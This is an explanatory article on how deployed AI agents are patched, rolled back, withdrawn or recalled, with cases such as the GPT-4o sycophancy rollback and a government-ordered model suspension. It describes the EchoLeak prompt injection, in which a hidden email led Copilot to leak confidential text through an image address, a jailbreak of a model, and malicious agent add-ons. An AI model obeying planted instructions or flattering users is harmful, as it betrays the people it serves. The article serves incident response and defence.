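# Patching and Recalling Deployed AI Agents: Hosted, Enterprise, Open-Weight and Blockchain-Based

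## What it means to patch or recall an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools that let it search files, run code, send email or move money. Most agents also keep some memory between tasks and hold passwords or keys for other services. Developers test agents before release, but some faults appear only in use. For example, attackers may learn to steer the model with instructions hidden in a web page, users may connect the agent to something nobody tested, or an update may break a working safeguard. Someone then has to change the agent, restrict it or take it out of use.

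Who can patch or recall an agent, and on how many of its running copies, depends mostly on where the agent's parts run. Most deployments follow one of four arrangements. A hosted assistant runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a website. In an enterprise deployment, a company or public body sets the agent up for its own staff or customers, connects it to its own data and often decides when to accept a new version. An open-weight agent runs on the user's own machine, with a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone may download. A blockchain-based agent holds assets and acts through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain and run by the network's computers.

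### The layers of an agent

The most popular definition, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), is "agent = model + harness", where the harness is all the software around the model. Someone can therefore repair an agent by training the model further or by changing only the software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts (model, harness, tools and the environment the agent runs in), each a possible point of oversight. A finer division works better for following a repair through to the last copy, because the person who can rewrite the agent's instructions is often not the person who can cancel its passwords. Its layers are the weights, the filters on input and output, the system prompt, the harness proper, the tools and add-ons, the memory and the credentials.

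Fixing the weights means training the model further, directly editing what it has learned, or replacing it with a different model. This is the deepest kind of fix, but it is slow and somewhat unpredictable. Even correcting a single fact, such as who heads a government, risks side effects on the model's other abilities, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). Further training may also leave a dangerous capability in place. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to teach a model to refuse, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability behind them.

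Filters are separate programs, sometimes smaller models, that check a model's inputs and outputs. A provider can add a new filter rule, such as one that blocks outputs resembling malware, without changing the model, and remove it if it blocks too much. But filters look for patterns, which attackers can change to avoid detection. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a rival's leaked model to generate attacks faster than a company can defend against them, and the company eventually withdraws its own model entirely.

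The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. Rewriting it is probably the quickest repair, but it is also the weakest, because it has no effect unless the model follows the new instructions.

The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the result to what the model will read next, and lets the model continue. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes guardrails and context management in its definition of the harness. Developers can fix a harness with an ordinary software release, without waiting for training. For example, they can add a rule that no payment goes out until the user has confirmed it. If the harness enforces the rule in code, it holds even when the model misbehaves. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes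 a digital avatar that answers viewers of live shopping streams. Its skills and tools have their own version numbers, so its operators can release a new version of one without changing the model's weights.

Tools and add-ons, many of them written by outsiders, connect the agent to email, databases and other companies' services. To fix one, the publisher releases a corrected version or the operator switches it off. A false or planted memory entry keeps misleading the agent even after someone has replaced the model, so the fix is to delete the entry or restore the whole memory to an earlier saved state. If a credential needs to be revoked, the service that issued it cancels it, and the agent can no longer use that service, whatever its weights or harness do. On personal machines, memory and credentials are often files on the disk, according to *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious agent tools.

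A fault in an agent can usually be repaired in several ways. If an agent obeys commands hidden in incoming email, its operator could filter such emails, add a warning to the system prompt, make the harness ask for approval before anything is sent, remove the send-mail tool, cancel the mailbox password, or have the model trained to ignore the commands. It makes sense to start with a crude repair, such as removing the tool, and follow with a thorough one. Even the thorough repair can be incomplete, because retraining the model doesn't delete memories an attacker has already planted, and the agent will still read them.

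### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Hosted assistant | Enterprise deployment | Open-weight agent on a user's machine | Blockchain-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider, or the customer if it holds a copy | Every user with a copy | Whoever supplies the computing for the model |
| Input and output filters | Provider | Provider and customer | User, if there are any | Computing supplier or deployer, if there are any |
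| System prompt | Provider; users may add instructions | Customer or the firm that built the agent | User | Deployer, or nobody once sealed |
| Harness | Provider | Customer or the firm that built the agent | Maintainers publish, user installs | Deployer or holder of the upgrade authority; otherwise nobody |
| Tools and add-ons | Provider offers, user enables | Customer's administrators | Publishers release, user installs | Holder of each contract's upgrade authority; otherwise nobody |
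| Memory | Provider stores it, user may edit it | Customer, or provider on its behalf | User | Deployer; nobody for what is on the chain |
| Credentials | User grants them; the outside service can cancel them | Customer's administrators and the outside service | User and the outside service | Holder of the signing key; no issuer can cancel it |

These are the usual cases, but many agents fit two columns. A coding agent may run its harness on a laptop while it calls a model on the provider's servers. The provider can change the model's weights overnight but has to wait for the user to update the harness. This kind of split control is normal. According to the AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, most agents run their developer's software on top of another company's model, and no single party is clearly responsible for the result.

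The enterprise column varies most because it depends on each contract's terms. A customer that uses the model through the provider's interface is close to the hosted case. A customer that holds the weights is closer to the open-weight case, except that the developer at least knows who the customer is. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to use such contracts to require partners to comply with the developer's corrections. This requirement gives the developer less control than being able to switch the model off directly, because the partner still has to act.

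A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer promise to patch or recall it. In the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals and that the company could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts an ordinary web key, which its issuer can restrict, with the private key that signs blockchain transactions. No issuer can restrict the private key, and whoever has it controls the assets. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes agents that generate their keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract the keys or sign in its place. The paper also treats all smart contracts as beyond recall, even by the people who wrote them.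 That is too sweeping, because many contracts have an upgrade authority, a key or a vote that can replace the code. The code is fixed only where no such authority exists, which is why "otherwise nobody" appears in the table.

### Patch, withdrawal and recall

A patch is a change made to any layer to remove a fault. A rollback returns the agent to an earlier version or an earlier saved state. It is quick because the old version already exists, but it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. Revocation cancels a key or permission but leaves the agent running. Shutdown stops the computation, whether by pausing a service or by cutting power to the machines.

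People most often confuse withdrawal with recall, which European law defines separately. The *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online guide to the EU AI Act defines a withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market. A recall applies to a system that deployers already have, and is any measure aimed at returning it to its provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Disabling a system remotely therefore counts as a recall, even if nothing is sent back. The 2026 amendment left both definitions unchanged, according to a version of *Article 3* that marks the amendment's changes.

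The Act's definition of recall refers to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition does not cover pulling an agent back from private users. Article 3 also defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, although the Commission may ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the European Commission's *Article 93*.

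The case of postmark-mcp shows that withdrawing a product does not recall the copies already in use. Developers downloaded this add-on, which let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service, from npm, a public registry of software packages. Its first fifteen versions were clean, but version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an address the package's author controlled. When Koi, the security company that found the line, asked the author about it, he did not reply and instead deleted the package from npm. That stopped all new downloads, but every machine that already had version 1.0.16 went on leaking mail, and nobody could recall those copies because nobody had a list of them. Koi put the number of affected organisations at about 300, but that is a guess based on 1,500 weekly downloads and an assumption that 20% were in active use.

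Revoking a publisher's access leaves the same gap. In June 2026 Microsoft reported that attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and published poisoned versions of more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. The packages were removed and, in a separate step, the attacker's right to publish more was revoked. Both steps protect future users, but the owners of machines that had already installed a package had to clean up for themselves, and uninstalling may not be enough. For another malicious agent tool, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481*, a public security advisory, tells owners to treat the whole computer as compromised and to replace every key on it from a different machine.

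For a hosted assistant, the distinction between stopping supply and stopping use nearly disappears. Users hold no copy, so when the provider stops supplying the service, it also stops all use. This is one reason people who discuss only hosted models tend to treat "pulling a model" as one simple act.

### The deployment-corrections framework

The fullest early account of that act is the one by O'Brien and colleagues, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2023. They borrow from incident response in cybersecurity and sort what a developer can do to a released model into five kinds of "deployment correction":

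1. User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts access back to an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits. It caps the number of prompts, of calls the model makes to other software, of users, or of applications built on the model.
3. Capability or feature restrictions. It shortens the text the model can take in at once, filters outputs, stops customers fine-tuning the model, limits its autonomy, or tries to train a dangerous ability out of it.
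4. Use case restrictions. It bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model, or limits which tools the model may use.
5. Shutdown. It takes the model off the market, powers it off, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves.

Developers can combine these measures. For example, they can withdraw a model from most people but keep it available to a list of approved users, such as emergency services. Most of the measures change access, filters or the harness, which helps explain why so many of them can be fast. Training the model to remove an ability and fine-tuning a narrower version are slower because both change the weights. The list omits an agent's memory and credentials, which matters more now than it did in 2023.

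The framework has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, settles who may decide to act, and agrees fallbacks with customers who would be in danger if the service stopped. During monitoring, it retests the released model, watches inputs and outputs, collects reports from users and the press, and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it alerts the authorities and contains the incident before repairing the cause, because the repair may need a lot of testing. In follow-up, it decides whether to restore service, notifies and refunds customers, and reviews why nobody caught the fault earlier.

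One of their hypothetical cases shows why preparation matters. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory responses, cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock, the security team has concluded that this is a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the playbook allows the team leader to shut the model down without them, and he or she does so. Without that authorization, the model would have kept running until one of them woke up.

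Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been out long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate longer when many products do. Even a response within hours can be too slow. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For failures like that, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers modelled on the circuit breakers in financial markets. *AIR* (2026) builds the response into the agent's own loop, with checks at run time followed by containment, recovery and steps to prevent a repeat. That should be faster than waiting for people to decide, though anyone who controls the harness can presumably remove it.

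All of this assumes that requests to the model pass through someone who can refuse them. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people reach through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream party. They exclude open-source models, for which they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". But they add in an appendix that most large-scale deployments, including those of open models, run on hardware owned by cloud companies, which could help find a harmful deployment and shut it down. The companies could not do this for a model on a laptop or a stolen copy on a machine nobody knows about.

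### Correction time, residual share and exposure

To compare the four architectures it helps to have a few quantities. Correction time is the time from the first sign of a fault until the fix is in force. It has five parts:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{distribute}} + t_{\text{adopt}}$$

Detection runs from the first sign of a fault to when someone recognises it. Then someone has to decide to act, someone has to build and test a fix, and the fix has to reach the places where copies run. In the last step, adoption, the people in charge of a copy install the fix or let it install itself. The last two steps can be very short on a provider's own servers, but on users' machines adoption may well take longer than the other four steps together. Response time does not include the time before the first sign. Copies of postmark-mcp were leaking mail before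 anyone noticed, and a quick response would not have undone those leaks.

Copies do not all adopt a fix at the same moment, so a single figure for $T$ hides a good deal. The residual share, $U(t)$, is the fraction of active copies still running the faulty version at time $t$. It starts at 1, stays there until the first copy gets the fix, and then falls at whatever rate adoption allows. Exposure over a period of length $H$ adds this up:

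$$E = N \int_0^H U(t)\,dt$$

$N$ is the number of copies active when timing starts, and a copy disabled by a recall counts as corrected. If time is measured in days, the result is in copy-days. For a hosted assistant, where one set of weights may serve every user, "copy" has to mean an account or session that still reaches the faulty version.

If every copy gets the fix before the period ends, the integral equals the average correction time across copies, and exposure is $N$ times that average. The median can be badly misleading because half the users may update within two days while the slowest tenth account for most of the exposure. If some share $u$ of the copies never gets the fix, $U(t)$ levels off at $u$, and exposure grows by $Nu$ copy-days every day for as long as those copies run.

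The formula also shows how withdrawal differs from recall. While faulty copies remain on offer, $N$ keeps growing, so one has to integrate $N(t)U(t)$ instead. Withdrawal stops that growth, but only a patch or a recall reduces $U(t)$.

Exposure measures time spent running a faulty version, which is only a proxy for harm. A faulty copy that can make payments is more dangerous than one that drafts letters. A cap on prompts or a ban on one tool can make each faulty copy less harmful without changing $U(t)$.

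### Reach, selectivity, verifiability and reversibility

Reach is the share of copies that a measure could affect given unlimited time. Unless users act on their own, the residual share $U(t)$ can never fall below one minus the reach. A provider that controls every server has a reach of 1. Once the developer of postmark-mcp had deleted the package, he had no way to reach any installed copy.

Selectivity is the ability to act on the affected copies, users or functions without disrupting the rest. An email service that cancelled the keys of every customer with a bad add-on would stop the leak but also block those customers' legitimate mail. Poor selectivity also slows the decision, because a company that can only switch everything off will want to be very sure before acting.

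A fix is verifiable if outsiders can confirm that it is in force, and mostly they cannot. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses to AI incidents that appear in 9,705 database entries, each represented by one news article. They warn that engineering fixes and retraining usually leave traces only in companies' internal records, and that a response reported in the press may be only an announcement. A hosted provider can at least count how many requests each version answers and could show an auditor the count, but nobody can do this for weights that anyone may download.

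Reversibility matters because alarms are sometimes false and fixes are sometimes worse than the fault. A provider can lift a cap on prompts as easily as it imposed it, but it cannot restore deleted weights unless a copy survives. A recall does not determine whether anyone can undo what the agent did before the fix. Algithami notes that nobody can roll back a finalised blockchain transaction without breaking the assumptions the network rests on. Elsewhere the damage lies in records and in people's lives. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes an example involving an older kind of system. The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefit, and a parliamentary inquiry found that it had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, with the algorithm out of use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had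 received any redress.

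## Hosted assistants: changing the model on the provider's servers

When an assistant runs on its provider's servers, the provider can change it for every user without anyone installing anything. How long a fault takes to correct therefore depends mainly on how fast the provider notices it, decides what to do and makes a fix that works.

### The steps of a server-side fix

A fix starts with a signal, such as a jump in a metric the provider monitors, a researcher's report or a wave of complaints. Staff must then work out whether the fault is real and which layer it is in. If a coding assistant starts writing worse code, for example, the cause could be the weights, the system prompt or a bug in the servers that run the model.

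An edit to the system prompt can go live within hours, and the provider can undo it just as easily. Providers also use the prompt to supply information a model lacks. In August, Willison (2026) reproduced prompt text that gave Claude, Anthropic's assistant, information about events in June, after its training data ended.

Adjusting an existing filter should be about as quick. A new filter usually takes days or weeks because the provider has to train a classifier (a smaller model that flags dangerous requests or answers) and check how many harmless requests it blocks.

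A rollback to an earlier model changes the weights without any new training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, one took about a day in 2025.

Retraining is the slow option. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on example answers written by people or by other models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, so a change meant to fix one trait can shift others. Developers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate it again. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in roughly GPT-4o's first year, or one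 every two to three months, though an urgent repair could presumably go faster.

Providers often use a staged rollout, sending a new version a small share of traffic first and increasing the share if nothing looks wrong. This way, a faulty version affects fewer people. OpenAI begins with an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new model while everyone else keeps the old one, and compares ratings, preferences and usage.

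A small test can miss rare faults. If a fault shows up in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of not meeting it in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

conversations. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations therefore needs about 300,000 of them, which even 1% of ChatGPT's users would produce quickly. The harder problem is that someone, or some measure in the test, has to recognise the fault when it appears.

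### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate the more agreeable answer higher, so training on their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

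OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its evaluations on fixed sets of questions looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good, because the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. People would be expected to like flattery, so the test probably counted the fault as an improvement. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the test results and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

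OpenAI staff watched early use and user feedback for two days and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. Free users got the old version back first. Chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback for paid users was still under way in a Tuesday post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

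The rollback was complete about four days after the rollout was. But the testers had noticed something before launch, and if that counts as the first sign, the correction took longer, and the provider spent much of that time deciding what to do.

The exposure can be roughly estimated too. Suppose the share of accounts on the faulty version rose evenly over one day, stayed at 100% for three days and then fell evenly over one day. Ignoring the prompt change, the exposure is

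$$E \approx N\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 4N$$

or about four days per account. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of accounts over the same period, exposure would have been a twentieth of that. Five percent of 500 million is still 25 million people, probably enough for complaints to surface. A longer pause at a small share would have been cheap protection, provided that staff paid attention to the complaints as well as the ratings.

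OpenAI said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It had released this update without much notice, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they have little way of knowing whether a tester's doubts have since stopped a launch.

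### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI chose when to roll back and which version to restore. Anthropic had much less choice in June 2026, when the US government forced it to act.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then jailbroke Fable 5, getting around its safeguards, and had it identify software vulnerabilities.

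Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells access to its models, told the government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 pm Eastern Time, according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a formal directive at 5:21 pm.

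The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was an export control that required a Commerce Department licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with financial and civil penalties for non-compliance (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (Reuters, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

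Although the directive covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider may know a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes the user's nationality. A business account can also serve thousands of people whom the provider never deals with directly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order easier to apply selectively, but presumably only if providers collected identity documents from a great many people.

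The shutdown was fast. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, three and a half hours after the directive, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Many customers use Anthropic's models through other companies, which also had to cut off access. Amazon Web Services told customers of Bedrock, its service for using AI models, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The copy of this notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) is timestamped 9:26 pm, 36 minutes after Anthropic's notice, though either company may have cut access before or after it posted. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, that same day, three days after adding it, and left Anthropic's other models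 running. Resellers add a step to a shutdown, but in these two cases it took hours at most.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It objected to treating such a narrow finding as "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

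In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of these vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

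The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Both sides could be right, since a company can respond too casually to a minor report. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what other techniques might unlock. On that broader question, Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

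On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could apply this rule because it knows which organisations are its customers, even when it doesn't know each user's citizenship. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on Anthropic's own products the next day.

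Access through the cloud services was less uniform. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, describes a test on 1 July in which Fable 5 worked through one route on Bedrock but returned errors on two others. Restoring the model took 19 days, whereas switching it off had taken less than five hours from the directive.

The new safeguard was a classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive cybersecurity, one of the uses Anthropic had been defending.

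Anthropic also committed to giving government officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before releasing it. It promised to tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick also mentioned an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In his earlier letter, which allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, he had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

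Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute between a company and a government, because they could argue about specific criteria instead of whether a finding is serious.

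### Slow detection and new faults

A provider must notice a problem before it can fix it, so slow detection delays the repair. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. The problem looked like normal variation at first, but three separate infrastructure bugs were causing it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations, according to the incident log in its *Model output quality* (2025).

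Something similar happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. The company began investigating complaints in early March and undid the last of three harmful changes on 20 April. According to Anthropic, each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first, the company could not reproduce the problems through its tests or its staff's own use of the product. Releasing changes to part of the traffic at a time limits the damage from each one, but when several overlap, staff may struggle to tell which one caused a problem.

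Some of these faults came from attempts to improve the product. InfoQ (2026) describes a change meant to reduce a cost, which had a bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once after an idle period. On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. Broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop for two of its models, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

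A 3% drop is small, but it shows the risk of using prompt edits as emergency repairs. The change did some harm despite passing weeks of testing, and a provider that rewrites the prompt on a Sunday night can test it for only a few hours. The risk may well be worth taking when the original fault is serious, but it is a reason to replace the emergency prompt soon with a better-tested fix, as OpenAI did with its rollback.

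### Users who rely on the model

Users may not want the fix. The people in OpenAI's A/B test seem to have liked the sycophantic version, so some users probably missed it after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. That was a product change, not a response to a safety emergency, but a provider that wants to remove a popular model for safety reasons should expect the same reaction and may delay its decision as a result.

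Organisations may have more to lose because they build a model into their work. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 only three days after its release, yet the British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The disruption would presumably have been much greater after a year of use. Some business customers pin a version to avoid unexpected changes, but this also delays fixes.

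### Dependence on a single provider

A provider that can repair an assistant for all its users can also withdraw it from all of them, and a government can order the withdrawal. Customers had no say in the decision to suspend Fable 5. Many European politicians saw the suspension as proof that relying on American AI is dangerous. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, for example, argued that others can shut off any infrastructure they control.

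The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) makes the objection in more detail. The council calls the suspension the moment when the threat of a "kill switch" became real, and points out that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. It also warns that moving data and computing to French soil would not remove the risk for American services, though it might give France some leverage in negotiations. A company under US jurisdiction has to obey a US order wherever its servers are.

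Customers can reduce this risk by using several providers. Siemens works with Chinese, American and European models, and Renault's suppliers include Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. If one model becomes unavailable, such a company can move its work to another, as long as the other model is good enough and isn't covered by the same order. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A customer with three American providers is therefore protected against one company's mistakes or bankruptcy, but much less against the US government. Adding a Chinese provider would help with that, but it would expose the customer to decisions by the Chinese government.

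Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should instead develop smaller, more efficient models and build alliances with like-minded countries. If European models are only a few percentage points behind, she doubts that closing the gap is worth an all-out race. This seems reasonable for most office work but less convincing for cybersecurity, where attackers may have access to the stronger model. The French council considers losing the best cybersecurity models a first-order vulnerability and wants Europe to build its own frontier models.

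Many businesses seem willing to accept the risk. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that most European firms currently put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Their preference is evidence that the alternatives are expensive or worse, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because a company choosing its own software has little reason to consider what happens if a country's hospitals and banks all lose the same model at the same time.

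The remaining reply is to keep the switch but limit who can order its use and on what grounds. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them to do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The June order fell well short of that. It did not go through an interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

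Better rules would reduce the risk of an arbitrary shutdown, though a French hospital would still have little influence over an American procedure. The EU has its own recall powers, but they can't compel a foreign company to keep a model available. The United States has a reason for restraint, according to Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but could encourage allies to reduce their dependence on American AI. Customers who want to rule out a remote shutdown entirely have to run a model from their own copy of the weights, but then the developer can't repair it remotely.

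## Enterprise deployments: pinned versions, customer approval and isolated networks

A customer that builds an agent into its business usually wants some say over when the agent changes. But a fix that needs the customer's consent doesn't take effect until the customer gets round to approving it. How much say the customer has depends mostly on where the model runs.

### Who has to act before a fix takes effect

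Among enterprise deployments, providers keep the most control over managed assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, runs on Microsoft's servers and answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Microsoft can change the model, the filters and the harness without the customer's approval. The customer's administrators decide which staff may use Copilot and which data it can reach, so they can restrict a faulty assistant, but most fixes require no action from them.

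Many companies instead write their own harness and reach a model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure. To replace a faulty model, the developer must train a better one, the cloud company must add it to its catalogue, and the customer must switch its software to the new version. Adding a filter rule may be the customer's job on one platform and the provider's on another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, notes that Amazon sells a filter layer that customers configure themselves, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers.

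Some developers, including Cohere and Mistral, license models so that customers can run a copy of the weights in their own cloud account. The developer can supply a corrected copy, but the customer's engineers have to load it and restart the service. The developer usually can't see the prompts, so it may not learn of a fault until the customer reports it. The cloud company could shut down the rented servers in an emergency, though this would also stop anything else running on them.

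On an isolated network, which has no internet connection, the customer controls nearly everything. Nobody outside can switch off the old model, and someone has to bring each new one in through an approved route, usually after a security review.

### EchoLeak and a flaw that some customers had to patch

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other documents, followed the attacker's instructions, and put confidential text from those documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the text to the attacker.

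Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May and disclosed it in June. It said that customers did not need to do anything and that it knew of none who had been affected. Although distributing and adopting the fix took almost no time, the whole correction took about four months, most of which presumably went into understanding the flaw and building a fix that worked.

In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their internal IT support. An attacker who knew only a user's email address could impersonate that user and direct ServiceNow's AI agents with that user's permissions. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts before the end of the month. Customers who ran their own copies of the software, and some hosted customers with unusual configurations, had to install the update themselves.

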